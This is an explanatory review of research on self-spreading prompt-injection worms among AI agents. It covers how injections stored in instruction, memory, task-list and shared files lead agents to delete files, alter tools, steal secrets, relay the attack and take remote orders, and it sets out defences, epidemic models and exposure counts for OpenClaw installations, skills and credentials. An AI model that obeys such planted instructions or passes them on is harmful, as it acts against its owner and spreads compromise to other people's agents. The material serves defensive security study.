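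Attacks developed this way spread steadily along chains of agents running Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, inexpensive model, and usually also worked on Gemini 3 Flash. They got agents to create a file with an advertisement, alter the developer's tools, delete files from the user's home folder, or run an installation script from an unknown source. An attempt to spread an order to steal secrets failed completely on Haiku but had some success on Gemini 3 Flash.

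Larger models gave mixed results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the team placed the attack in its instruction file, it deleted the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted strongly, but less so when its persona file, SOUL.md, was empty. GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as Haiku, so leading models are not necessarily resistant. Some of the team work at Anthropic, which makes both Sonnet and Haiku, but the results for Haiku were poor.

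The study also confirms that an attack spreads more when it is saved in the instruction file, SOUL.md. Agents with the attack in that file infected their partner in 55% of meetings, compared with 17% for agents that had saved it in another file, mostly because the second group never tried to pass it on. Agents with a task to do also spread the attack less, because they focused on the task and failed to pass it on.

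The two studies seem to disagree on the value of warnings. Papadopoulos and colleagues added one paragraph about ideas that try to spread themselves, which gave agents almost complete immunity, even against attacks designed to overcome it. Some warned agents persuaded infected ones to clean their files. The difference may come from the models, or from a warning that described this exact kind of attack. It may also come from how the attacks spread, because those in the Papadopoulos study relied on persuasion between agents, whereas AgentWorm succeeded most often through skills. A warning is easy to add, but the AgentWorm results are a good reason not to rely on it alone.

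Papadopoulos and colleagues then tried to spread their attacks through a private copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Text-only attacks failed, because agents trusted posts less than direct messages and each repost diluted the text. One attack had moderate success on Gemini 3 Flash, but it used an installation script to overwrite SOUL.md, as ordinary malware would. The team found several attempts on the real Moltbook and no sign that any had spread very far.

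Most personal agents rarely talk to one another, on Moltbook or anywhere else, but *Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026) showed that an attack can still spread between them through the reports, notes and other files that their owners exchange. The experiment simulated small offices and groups of friends in which each person had an OpenClaw assistant with a private memory, and the assistants could not contact each other. An assistant that read a poisoned file stored the attack in its memory and put it into files that it later wrote for other people.

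The main version of this attack relied on an outside service run by the attacker. Each infected assistant was instructed to send its finished files to this service, which inserted a fresh copy of the attack and sent them back. This avoided the gradual loss of wording that had limited AgentWorm's direct messages. Starting from one poisoned file, the attack reached an average of 38% of assistants running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 47% with Kimi-K2.6, 85% with GPT-OSS-120B and 98% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro across 36 simulated groups of 3 to 12 people. In groups of 30, starting from three poisoned files, it reached 60% to 80% of the Luna assistants, in chains of up to eight steps.

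Clearing an assistant's memory wouldn't end such an outbreak, because the infected files would remain in circulation. In one DeepSeek run, a single file kept infecting new readers for 41 of the simulation's time steps and led to 22 of the 30 infections. This form of the attack depends on the attacker's service staying online. It would also fail if an assistant could send files only to approved addresses, or had to ask its owner before using a new one. A memory filter that looked for instructions that seemed to come from someone other than the user caught every infected memory from the main attack, but it also flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones.

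The study shows why a model that resists attacks in testing should not be called immune. The team needed 4,002 test jobs to find an attack that spread on Luna, and early results had looked poor. They stopped working on Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost, when the attack was reaching a second assistant about a fifth of the time. They found no attack that spread on Sonnet, but an attacker with a larger budget might.

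Developers can run the same kind of search to strengthen their models. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model trained to find such weaknesses before release, and OpenAI's earlier models were highly vulnerable to it. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, OpenAI has also reported that while it was training models against attacks, prompt injections emerged that copied themselves into emails, files and Slack messages, though they affected only simulated tools. None of these studies tested a worm on the strongest models available by the end of 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so it is unknown how well those models would resist one.

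### A worm that crosses between agent programs

AgentWorm needed adapting before it would work on Hermes. However, in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) report a worm from May that moved between different agent programs without any changes. They tested three open-source programs but don't name them because the developers were still working on fixes. They analyzed the source code and found 31 files or similar stores that an agent could write to and that the program would later show to the model.

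The most useful files for an attacker were "heartbeat" files, task lists that the program checks on a schedule, much as OpenClaw runs its own heartbeat every half hour. An agent reads a malicious message in a shared channel and saves some of it in its task list. At the next scheduled check, the program shows the list to the model, which follows the instructions and posts the worm to the channel without anyone restarting the agent or sending it another message. Zha and Wang found that models followed instructions in these lists more readily than those in identity or policy files, perhaps because the program presents a task list as a current request and the other files as background.

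The worm infected three agents in a row, both on each program and across different programs. In another test, an agent that could only handle files and send messages passed the attack to one that could run commands, which then ran them for the attacker. Restricting one agent's abilities therefore doesn't protect a more powerful agent that trusts its messages.

These results show that the attack can work, but give little idea of how often it does. Zha and Wang don't state the number of trials, and they rate obedience only as "high" or "lower". The only exact success rate, 100%, comes from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, two small models that were already old in 2026.

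The proposed defence starts from the observation that a file worm needs three events in order: the agent writes text from an untrusted source to a file, later reads the file back, and then does something risky, such as sending a message or changing its instructions. Each event is normal on its own, so ordinary permissions can't distinguish the worm from legitimate work. In one program, turning off messaging stopped the worm from spreading but left it in the file, while turning off file writing kept it out of the file but didn't stop it from spreading. Turning off both stopped the worm entirely but also made the agent much less useful.

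Zha and Wang propose that the program, not the model, should track where text came from. Their system, RTW-A, labels any file that contains untrusted text and won't show it to a model that can still take risky actions. It locks the files that define the agent's identity and rules. It holds new memories separately until they pass fixed checks on their source, format and authority. After the model reads anything from outside, such as an email, it can't take riskier actions until the program clears its context, an outside check approves the material, or someone approves the action.

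The paper proves that no worm can complete the three events under this system. If a worm comes back through a file, the program blocks the read, and if the text arrives directly from outside, it blocks the risky action that would follow. The argument is sound, but it depends on the program intercepting every relevant read and risky action and never losing its labels, so a single overlooked way to send a message would be enough to break it.

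A personal agent would also reach the restricted state very quickly. After the first message from a stranger, it could still summarise mail but couldn't send a reply without approval. Zha and Wang report that the defence stopped all of their attacks on one program without disrupting normal work, but they give no measurements for either claim. RTW-A would let an agent keep more of its files than OpenClaw's sandbox does, but it would require far more complicated software.

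### A worm that brings its own model

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of worm, whose victims don't need to have an AI agent. The worm is itself an agent. It breaks into computers through software flaws and weak settings, and a freely available language model plans each attack. It runs this model on graphics processors in the machines it has already taken over, so no AI company can cut it off. In June 2026 the team reported 15 runs of seven days each on an isolated network of 33 machines, all with common weaknesses that the team had planted. On average, the worm gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. It also read public advisories to exploit three flaws published after the model's training ended. Filters against prompt injection would not stop it. The usual protections against break-ins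 still apply, although owners would have less time to install updates.

### Remote control through prompts

To run a botnet, an attacker must also be able to send new orders to agents that are already infected. An agent can receive these orders through prompts if the attacker's earlier instructions survive in its files or memory and make it keep fetching text from somewhere the attacker can edit. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) looked for such command and control in 36 attacks and studies from February 2023 to January 2026 and found it in only two.

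In October 2024, an attack called ChatGPT ZombAI planted instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory when the user visited a web page. ChatGPT then repeatedly checked a page on GitHub for new orders. In January 2026, an attack called Reprompt made Microsoft's Copilot fetch one prompt after another from an attacker's server, but the attacker's control lasted only for the session.

Neither attack spread to other users. Eleven of the 36 moved from one agent, application or user to another, but none of these had command and control through prompts. The survey covers prominent cases, many of them demonstrations by researchers, so it can't show what criminals most often do. It does suggest that by early 2026 nobody had publicly combined spreading with control through prompts, the two abilities a prompt-based botnet would need.

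AgentWorm came closer a few months later, with a payload instructing each infected agent to fetch a task from the attacker's address at the start of a session. With this payload, the full cycle, including passing the worm on, succeeded in 57% of trials, ranging from 26% with Kimi to 94% with Minimax. Zhang and colleagues argue that the channel would keep working even if the owner turned off the command tool. Their defence tests contradict this, at least for the version they built, because that version used the tool to fetch the task.

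The trials also tested only whether an agent fetched and carried out one task. Nobody has yet demonstrated sending a series of different orders to a large group of agents. Agents that look for orders when a session starts would be poorly suited to a coordinated flood like Mirai's, which depends on timing. Timing matters much less for stealing mail or tokens, and an attacker could accept that some agents refuse.

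Attackers who can get an agent to run commands have an easier option, which is to make it run a conventional remote-control program. Prompt injections did this in several of the cases that Brodt and colleagues reviewed, including attacks on Claude's computer-use feature and the coding agent Devin. The HalluSquatting experiments did the same. Security software has a fair chance of catching such a program, whereas orders hidden in prompts leave no unusual program to find, and the traffic may look normal too. Blocking unfamiliar addresses wouldn't have stopped ChatGPT ZombAI, because it used GitHub, which many agents have good reason to visit.

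## Models of how far an infection would spread

AgentWorm spread along chains of at most five agents. Zhang and colleagues used a model from epidemiology to estimate how it would spread among 40,000, the number of active OpenClaw instances that the project's telemetry showed in April 2026.

### The model and its formula

In a susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model, each agent is either infected or susceptible, meaning clean but open to infection. An agent that its owner cleans becomes susceptible again at once, like a person who has recovered from a cold. Time passes in "interaction cycles", and three numbers determine the outcome:

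- k is the number of other agents that each agent meets per cycle. The study mostly uses 5.
- s is the attack success rate, which ranged from 0.40 to 0.84 depending on the language model.
- g is the share of infected agents that owners clean in each cycle. The study's baseline is 0.05.

While nearly all agents are clean, each infected agent infects k times s others per cycle, so the number of infected agents grows by a factor of 1 + ks. A continuous growth rate of b = ln(1 + ks) has the same effect, where ln is the natural logarithm. Cleanup leaves a share of 1 − g still infected, which corresponds to a continuous rate of decline of c = −ln(1 − g). As the infection spreads, more of the agents it meets already have it, so growth slows in proportion to the share that are still clean. If x is the infected share, growth and cleanup balance when b(1 − x) = c, and the infection settles at:

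x = 1 − c/b

This is above zero only if b is greater than c, that is, if 1 + ks is greater than 1/(1 − g). The condition for the infection to survive is therefore:

ks > g/(1 − g)

With k = 5 and s = 0.40, b is ln 3, or about 1.10. If owners clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, c is about 0.05 and the infection settles at 95% of all agents. If they clean half, c is about 0.69 and it settles at 37%. The table applies the formula with k = 5 to the most resistant language model, the average and the least resistant.

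| Success rate | Settled share, 5% cleaned per cycle | Settled share, 50% cleaned per cycle | Cleanup per cycle that ends the infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (Kimi) | 95% | 37% | 67% |
| 0.63 (average) | 96% | 51% | 76% |
| 0.84 (Minimax) | 97% | 58% | 81% |

If each agent meets only one other per cycle (k = 1) and owners clean half of the infected agents, the infection survives only if ks > 1, where s is the attack's success rate. Since s can't exceed 1, the infection would die out even if every attack succeeded. With 5% cleanup, it would survive at k = 1 and, at the average success rate, settle at roughly 90% of agents.

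Zhang and colleagues conclude that frequent cleanup alone can't prevent widespread infection. That holds for the two cleanup rates they tried, but a high enough rate would end the infection, as the last column shows. Whether owners could reach such a rate depends on the length of a cycle, which the study doesn't give in hours. If a cycle is half an hour, like OpenClaw's scheduled check, a Minimax infection would at first double about every 13 minutes, and with 5% cleanup the average infection would last ten hours. Few owners would notice that quickly. If a cycle is a day, the infection would at first double about every ten hours and the average infection would last 20 days, which seems more realistic.

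The settled share also counts only the agents infected at one moment. In the 37% case, owners keep cleaning agents and the worm keeps infecting others, so within ten cycles of settling, about 98% of agents would have been infected at least once. An attacker who wants to flood a website could use only the 37% infected at the time, but one who copies credentials could collect them from the full 98%, because a stolen token may still work after the owner has cleaned the agent.

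### How often agents meet

Zhang and colleagues call five peers per cycle conservative but don't base it on any measurement. The best data on contact between agents come from Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) analyzes 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days. It reports 1,151,825 pairs in which one agent had interacted with another, among about 120,000 agents. That is fewer than ten partners per agent, and at that rate an agent would need about three weeks to meet five others.

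The true rate of exposure could be higher, because an agent can be infected by a post that it reads but doesn't answer. Of the agents that had posted or commented at least five times, 93% had stopped before the last two days of the period. A worm that needs an agent to restart and then talk to others would lose many of its carriers when they stopped, but the epidemic model assumes a fixed population that stays active.

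Most posts on Moltbook also led to little or no conversation. About 60% received no comments, and in 86% of the threads with comments, nobody replied to one. An agent that posted the worm there would rarely get the repeated attempts that AgentWorm's success rates depend on, so those rates can't simply be combined with Moltbook's contact rate.

Moltbook is unusual because it exists for agents to talk to each other, whereas most personal agents talk mainly to people. *GCAgent* (2026) describes a system that has put over a million AI agents into group chats, where those designed for entertainment join an average of 18 conversations a day. But these conversations are with human users, and the few agents designed for practical tasks are much less active. The epidemic model depends most on how often ordinary personal agents exchange messages with other people's agents, and nobody seems to have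 measured this.

The model also assumes equal mixing, where every agent is equally likely to meet every other. Mixing on Moltbook was far from equal. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that a small group of agents started exceptionally many interactions, and that well-connected agents mostly dealt with poorly connected ones. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) put the inequality of activity among 6,159 early agents at 0.84, on a scale where 0 means all agents are equally active and 1 means a single agent does everything.

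*Share-Borne AI Virus* simulated offices where assistants infected each other through shared files. Contact was uneven, and a minority of assistants caused most of the spread. In the groups of 30, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the spread. The three that infected the most others each had the most readers in their group. Assistants infected early passed the attack to between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average, depending on the language model. In the AgentWorm projection, an agent running Kimi would infect two others in every cycle for an average of 20 cycles, or 40 in all if there were always enough clean agents to meet. The comparison is rough, because a group of 30 is too small for 40 infections and the figures for early spread rest on only 19 to 30 infections per language model. Still, the number of infections in the simulated offices grew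 roughly in a straight line, by about one assistant every two time steps, because most clean assistants had not yet read an infected file.

Uneven contact makes outbreaks harder to predict. A worm that starts with a rarely read agent will often fail to spread, but one that reaches a widely read agent early can survive in conditions where it would die out in an evenly mixed population. Defenders could stop much of the spread by checking the files of a few people with many readers.

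### One success rate, no patches and 40,000 agents

The projection assumes the attack has the same success rate against every agent, which hides the effect of immune agents. Suppose half of all agents are immune, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 was in the *Mind Viruses* study, and the attack succeeds against the rest 80% of the time. The average success rate is then 40%, and the formula projects that 95% of agents would be infected at the baseline. But the infection can't reach the immune half, so it would settle at about 48% of all agents.

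In another respect, the success rates are too low, because agents can spread the worm without running its payload. Kimi passed the worm on in 55% of trials, and using 0.55 instead of 0.40 raises its settled share under 50% cleanup from 37% to 48%. However, Zhang and colleagues expect lower success rates outside the laboratory, because real chats contain a lot of other traffic and people may notice one agent asking another to change its settings.

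An SIS model assumes that cleaned agents can catch the worm again, which is reasonable if owners only delete the infected text. But owners who remove the worm may also turn on the sandbox, and OpenClaw's developers could release an update. Each protected agent would then permanently leave the susceptible group. An SIS model omits this, so it cannot reproduce an outbreak that ends because too few susceptible agents remain.

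It also leaves out any central operator who could intervene. Agents join Moltbook by installing a skill that tells them to fetch a list of instructions from Moltbook's server every half hour and follow it. When the operators redesigned that list in March 2026, daily posts halved, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues. Strict limits changed the agents' behaviour immediately, while advice had little effect until it became a step in the list. The operators could therefore slow a worm across the whole site within hours. However, an attacker who gained control of the list could give orders to all of these agents without a worm.

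The settled share doesn't depend on the population of 40,000, and a population ten times as large would delay a Minimax infection by only one or two cycles. The population does determine how many agents 95% amounts to, and other counts are much higher. *Agents of Chaos* gives 2.6 million registered agents for Moltbook's first weeks, although registering took a single request with no log-in, and only about 120,000 agents posted during the 40 days. Meta's personal agent Muse gained over 500,000 users in its first week in September 2026, according to ClawBeat's *Meta's AI agent Muse draws 500,000 users in a week* (2026), a summary of a report in The Decoder. These agents don't form one population in which any agent can meet any other. Muse users, for example, depend on Meta, which could presumably change the software for all of them at once.

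### How Mirai grew and shrank

A susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model fits the Mirai botnet better than it fits personal agents. Mirai contacted random internet addresses, so an infected device was almost equally likely to reach any vulnerable one. Restarting an infected camera removed the malware, but the camera could be infected again. Even so, the model would have predicted the botnet's size poorly.

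Antonakakis and colleagues found that Mirai's creators first scanned the internet for about two hours from a single machine. The botnet appeared 40 minutes later. It had 834 devices within a minute, 11,000 within ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours. The researchers give an initial doubling time of 75 minutes, compared with 37 minutes for Code Red and nine for Blaster, two earlier worms. But 75 minutes is the average over the full 20 hours, starting from one device. After the first ten minutes, Mirai took nearly eight hours on average to double. The initial burst probably consisted of devices that the first scan had already found. Anyone who had estimated k and s from the first ten minutes would have expected a much faster outbreak.

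In September 2016 Mirai levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 infected devices, as an SIS model would predict. But in late November a variant began to exploit a flaw in home routers, and the total jumped to 600,000. Deutsche Telekom patched its customers' routers soon afterwards, and by the end of February 2017 only about 100,000 devices were still infected.

Much of the long-term decline happened in a few networks. Telefónica Colombia had 38,589 fewer infected devices in February than in September, a fall of 98.5%, and the Vietnamese operator VNPT had 90% fewer. Antonakakis and colleagues take this as a sign that some operators had acted against Mirai. Ten operators had hosted 44% of the infections at the September peak, so a few companies could make a large difference. Personal agents depend on a similarly small number of companies for their language models, skills and chat services. Any of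 these companies could change the course of an outbreak, and a model with fixed values of k, s and g can't represent that change.

Chance adds to the uncertainty, especially close to the survival threshold. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated how a post spreads among 1,000 agents, running 500 cascades for each starting condition. In sparse networks, the final size of the cascade rose smoothly with the number of agents that started sharing. In denser networks it jumped at a tipping point, and near that point, runs with the same settings either spread widely or died out. A worm near its threshold would probably be just as unpredictable, although catching a worm is not the same as sharing a post.

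### Which controls matter most

An epidemic model is more useful for comparing defences than for predicting the number of victims. The next table starts from the average success rate across the four language models on which Zhang and colleagues tested defences, and applies the formula to each change.

| Change | k | s | g | Settled share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Most specific written warning | 5 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 95% |
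| Half as many contacts | 2.5 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 95% |
| Ten times as much cleanup | 5 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 52% |
| All three of these | 2.5 | 0.37 | 0.50 | Dies out |
| Sandbox on every agent | 5 | 0 | 0.05 | Dies out |

The warning nearly halves the success rate but hardly changes the outcome, because the baseline is far above the success rate of about 1% below which the infection would die out at k = 5 and g = 0.05. Limits on commands are not in the table because they stopped the payload but not the spread. Agents with these limits still passed the worm on at a 70% rate, which would give a settled share of about 97%.

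However, this ranking depends on the assumed contact rate. If agents met a new peer about every four days, as on Moltbook, and owners cleaned 10% of infected agents a day, a worm with a success rate of 0.65 would settle at about 27% of agents. The written warning, which is nearly useless among agents in constant contact, would then be enough to end the infection, because the contact rate of 0.24 a day times the reduced success rate of 0.37 is below the threshold of 0.11. Only the sandbox works at any contact rate, because it stops the worm from saving itself at all.

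## Scans and stolen data: how many agents are within reach

The AgentWorm projection's figure of 40,000 agents came from OpenClaw's own telemetry. Several companies have instead searched the internet for OpenClaw's control page, where the owner or anyone else who gets in can direct the agent. Their counts for early 2026 range from about 21,000 to half a million.

### Installations visible on the internet

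Censys, which sells data from continuous internet scans, found 21,639 installations of OpenClaw on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. The search, described in *OpenClaw in the Wild*, checked the title of the control page for only the program's two older names, Clawdbot and Moltbot. It therefore missed any installation that already showed the name OpenClaw, introduced the day before.

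The security company Bitsight scanned OpenClaw's default port (the numbered channel on which a program accepts connections) across the internet every day from 27 January to 8 February. Cruz reports in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* that the scans found more than 30,000 distinct installations. This cumulative total includes installations that had gone offline by the end but excludes any that used a different port.

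SecurityScorecard, which rates companies' security, reports in *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* that it found over 40,000 OpenClaw installations in its first 24 hours of scanning. It looked for the control page's icon and for security certificates and domain names associated with OpenClaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives the exact figure as 40,214 instances on 28,663 internet addresses, so an instance is not always a separate machine. By 12 February the count had passed 135,000, according to Constantinescu (2026) in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*. SecurityScorecard attributes the growth to rapid adoption, but the count more than tripled within days of the first scan, probably in part because scanning was still finding older installations.

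The most recent count with a clear date and method is from 31 March. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) found 63,070 live installations by searching Censys's data for OpenClaw on four ports, and concluded that exposure had fallen by about 53% since February. Around the same time, an executive at the security company Cato Networks checked Censys during an interview and saw "almost half a million", according to Claw Times. That figure is about eight times higher, and may include other ports or installations that were no longer online. An undated list, fanweixiao's *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard*, goes up to 605,904, but it also promotes a company that sells hosting for agents.

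The estimates differ too much to tell with confidence whether exposure rose or fell during March. Even the lowest March figure is well above the 40,000 active installations in OpenClaw's April telemetry, possibly because many of the visible installations are idle experiments or have telemetry turned off.

### Why owners expose their agents

Constantinescu, writing for the security software company Bitdefender, blames the exposure on OpenClaw's defaults, saying that OpenClaw accepts connections from any network unless the owner restricts it. Censys says the default is the opposite, with OpenClaw accepting connections only from the computer it runs on. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)*, a community review of the code as it stood that month, explains the contradiction. It found that a normal installation accepted only local connections, but that the settings supplied for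 Docker, a popular way of packaging software for servers, opened it to the network.

Many owners changed the default because they wanted to reach the agent from anywhere. As Cruz describes it, the owner rents a cheap server and sets OpenClaw to accept outside connections, but the control page then doesn't work over an unencrypted connection. The error message mentions a setting that removes the restriction, so the owner turns it on. Other owners put a second program in front of OpenClaw to pass on outside requests. OpenClaw then treats every visitor as local, which can leave the control page without a log-in.

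The log-in rules changed in early 2026. Earlier versions could run without any log-in, but the first release under the name OpenClaw removed that option, and by February the program would not start on a network address without a password or token. It didn't require a strong one, though, and Cruz was able to set the token to the single letter "a".

### Visible, vulnerable and compromised

An installation is visible if its control page can be reached from the internet. Most of the visible installations that Censys found still required a token. An installation is vulnerable if it has a known flaw that an attacker could use, and compromised if an attacker has got in.

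SecurityScorecard's own article classed 35.4% of the installations as vulnerable, while Infosecurity Magazine's report on the same research gives 63%. The two figures may cover different flaws or different days. OpenClaw's developers had already fixed the three flaws that SecurityScorecard cited, but 78% of the installations still displayed one of the program's older names, which suggests that their owners had not updated. Even without the fixes, an attacker can exploit one of the three flaws only if the owner clicks on a malicious link.

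An installation can also become vulnerable without changing. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April, including 150 in the last twelve days of February. An owner who was up to date on 12 February could have been running a vulnerable version by the end of the month. According to *ASTELD* (2026), attackers could use known flaws to directly take over more than 15,000 of the roughly 500,000 installations reported in late March. That is about 3%, far below the February percentages, but 15,000 installations would still make a sizeable botnet.

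Evidence of actual compromise is much weaker. SecurityScorecard linked 549 of the first 40,214 installations it found to earlier breaches, and Infosecurity Magazine took this to mean that attacks were already happening. But those breaches could have happened before the owner installed OpenClaw, or could have involved a previous customer of the same cloud company, since these companies reuse IP addresses. The tens of thousands of links that Constantinescu mentions in the later data have the same problem.

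On 31 March, 9,993 IP addresses were probing OpenClaw's default port, and the monitoring company GreyNoise classed 3,282 of them as malicious, according to CyberDesserts. Other programs also use that port, so some of the probes may have had other targets. Jeremy Turner, SecurityScorecard's head of threat intelligence, considers it "pretty safe to say" that somebody will try to build a botnet from exposed installations, and the method could be much like Mirai's.

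These counts leave out agents that accept only local connections, but such agents still read strangers' emails and can install malicious skills. An attacker could therefore reach more agents through text or skills than any scan can find.

### How many ClawHub skills are malicious

Audits of ClawHub have judged between 0.3% and 12% of its skills to be malicious. The highest figure comes from the security company Koi, which audited 2,857 skills around the end of January 2026 and judged 341 to be malicious. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that Koi later raised its total to 824 as the registry grew. By 5 February, the security team Antiy CERT had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) notes that publishing a skill took only a text file and an account more than a week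 old. A few people could therefore raise the malicious share very quickly.

In the same week, a team at the security company Snyk examined 3,984 skills, nearly all from ClawHub, and reached a much lower figure. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report*, confirmed by hand that 76 of them, or 1.9%, were malicious. This is a minimum, because they didn't have time to check every skill their scanner flagged. The scanner raised at least one critical warning about 13.4% of the skills. Snyk has an interest in this larger number because it released the scanner and recommends it to users, but the team does distinguish malicious skills from vulnerable ones. An honest skill that reads public forum posts, for example, can still expose its user to prompt injection.

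The 0.3% comes from ClawHub's own automated review, which rated 61.9% of the 67,453 skills on the site on 31 May as clean, 37.8% as suspicious and 0.3%, or 206 skills, as malicious. A language model, almost always GPT-5.5, chose each rating after seeing the results of three scanners and information about where the skill came from. Koc and colleagues work for the OpenClaw Foundation and for NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners. They warn against treating the ratings as a measure of how common malicious skills are.

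The labels are also broader than they sound. "Suspicious" can mean that a skill asks for wide access or doesn't explain what it does, and ClawHub gave this label to a TV remote-control skill by a well-known OpenClaw maintainer. One of the "malicious" skills was a browser tool that openly advertised ways around bot checks, but such a tool doesn't necessarily harm the person who installs it. ClawHub takes down skills it judges malicious, so a count on a single day misses those already removed.

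Scanners rarely agree about which skills are dangerous. On ClawHub, which has three scanners, 82% of flagged skills were flagged by only one. On Skills.sh, another marketplace, at least one of five scanners flagged 19% of skills, but all five agreed on only 33 skills, according to *Context Matters* (2026).

In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (November 2026), Yang, Ying and colleagues tested six scanners against a stricter definition that counts a skill as malicious only if its author meant to harm the user. They rechecked 157 skills that an earlier study had labelled malicious and confirmed only 95 of them. NVIDIA's scanner advised against installing 45.8% of the ClawHub skills for which the researchers had its results.

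The most accurate scanner in the tests, which no marketplace uses, missed 7.0% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless ones. If those rates held for ClawHub in May, and if its 206 malicious verdicts were correct, the scanner would catch about 190 malicious skills and flag over 4,200 harmless ones. Only about one warning in 23 would be correct, and owners would probably start to ignore them.

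The best sample comes from SkillsMP, a much larger marketplace. For *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues drew 17,022 of its skills at random in February. They looked only for skills that exposed credentials, ran the suspicious ones in a sealed environment, and had three people review the results. They judged 83 to be malicious, or 0.5%. Including other kinds of malicious skill would raise that share, but around 1% seems more plausible for a large marketplace than 12%.

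Even an exact share of malicious skills would not give the number of hijacked agents, because one popular skill can reach more people than hundreds that nobody installs. Download counts don't help much because publishers can inflate them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues saw many malicious skills with high download counts before ClawHub removed them.

### Tokens in an infostealer dump

Infostealers can take credentials from computers that internet scans cannot detect. Criminals sell the stolen data in bulk and give some away to attract subscribers. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* analyses one free collection, released on the messaging service Telegram on 2 August 2026. It contained data from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries.

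Okta found 44,791 unique JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), a common type of signed token that contains its holder's permissions and often an expiry date. Only 555, about 1%, were likely log-ins for AI services. A separate search found 2,937 encrypted log-in tokens, mostly from OpenAI. Across both types, 1,843 tokens had not expired on the day of the release. That figure is not a reliable count of accessible AI accounts, because it is unclear whether it includes JWTs unrelated to AI, and a token can stop working before its expiry date if the user logs out or the service cancels it.

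Browser cookies were more common. The data included 561 log-in cookies from Anthropic, taken from 404 computers, and 9,829 from Google, taken from 4,144 computers. Of these, 29% of the Anthropic cookies and 94% of the Google cookies had not expired. Okta concludes that most of the infected computers held AI-related session tokens, but this is true only if every Google log-in counts as AI-related. The Google cookies may well be more useful to an attacker interested in personal agents, because the same log-in covers Google's other services.

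The search also found 24 API keys for Google Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter that still worked. Okta reports that newer infostealers target AI tools' settings files, where owners often keep these keys. A thief can use such a key to run AI models at the owner's expense, but not to access the owner's mail.

One dump can show that criminals have working AI credentials and which types they collect, but not how common such thefts are. Okta calls this one relatively small, and because it was a free sample, the sellers may have kept the most valuable data for paying customers. Okta also doesn't state in its analysis how many of the computers ran a personal agent. The company sells protection against stolen sessions, but its published counts are detailed enough to separate the AI log-ins from the rest.

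### How agents and their connectors hold credentials

Many agents reach outside services through Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, connectors that follow a standard Anthropic introduced in November 2024. These servers can run on the owner's computer or on the internet. There is better data on how they handle log-ins than there is on personal agents themselves.

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live remote MCP servers on the internet. About 41% let anyone use their tools without logging in, 29% relied on a fixed token or key, and 30% used OAuth. Most of the open servers the team looked at were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data, but one gave access to more than 5,000 customer records.

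Most of the live servers Zhou and colleagues studied did not use OAuth, and it was even rarer in two other samples. *Exposed by Design* (2026) examined 414 servers on the internet and found that 92% didn't use it. Fixed tokens on those servers were often predictable or even empty. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of the published code of 5,205 servers, in which 88% needed credentials, 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth. Published code includes many projects that hardly anyone runs, which may partly explain why OAuth was rarer there than among Zhou and colleagues' live servers.

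OAuth doesn't guarantee security either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it and found at least one flaw in every one. 97% of the servers had a flaw involving the feature that lets a new program register itself without anyone's approval. But the team could test only servers that offered this feature, so the result doesn't apply to all OAuth servers.

Skills also leak credentials. In Chen and colleagues' random sample, 520 skills (3.1%) exposed them, 84% of these through carelessness rather than malice. The most common mistake was to leave in a line of code that printed a key during testing. This matters much more in an agent than in an ordinary program, because the agent's software passes whatever a skill prints to the language model, and anyone who can talk to the agent may then be able to ask for the key.

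Keeping an API key out of the main configuration file may not protect it. Cruz asked a test copy of OpenClaw for its configuration file, which did not contain the Anthropic API key. When Cruz then asked for the key, the agent searched the computer and found it. This was a single demonstration, but it is consistent with the OpenClaw developers' warning about plain-text credentials.

Leaked keys can remain usable for a long time. *Agent Authenticator* cites a 2026 survey of public GitHub projects that found 24,008 secrets in MCP settings files; 2,117 of those secrets (about 9%) still worked. Chen and colleagues reported their findings to SkillsMP, and developers then fixed 92% of the cases in which a key was written directly into a skill. But keys that developers had deleted from 107 original projects were still present in more than 50 independent copies. Anyone who finds a copy can use the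 key until its owner revokes it.

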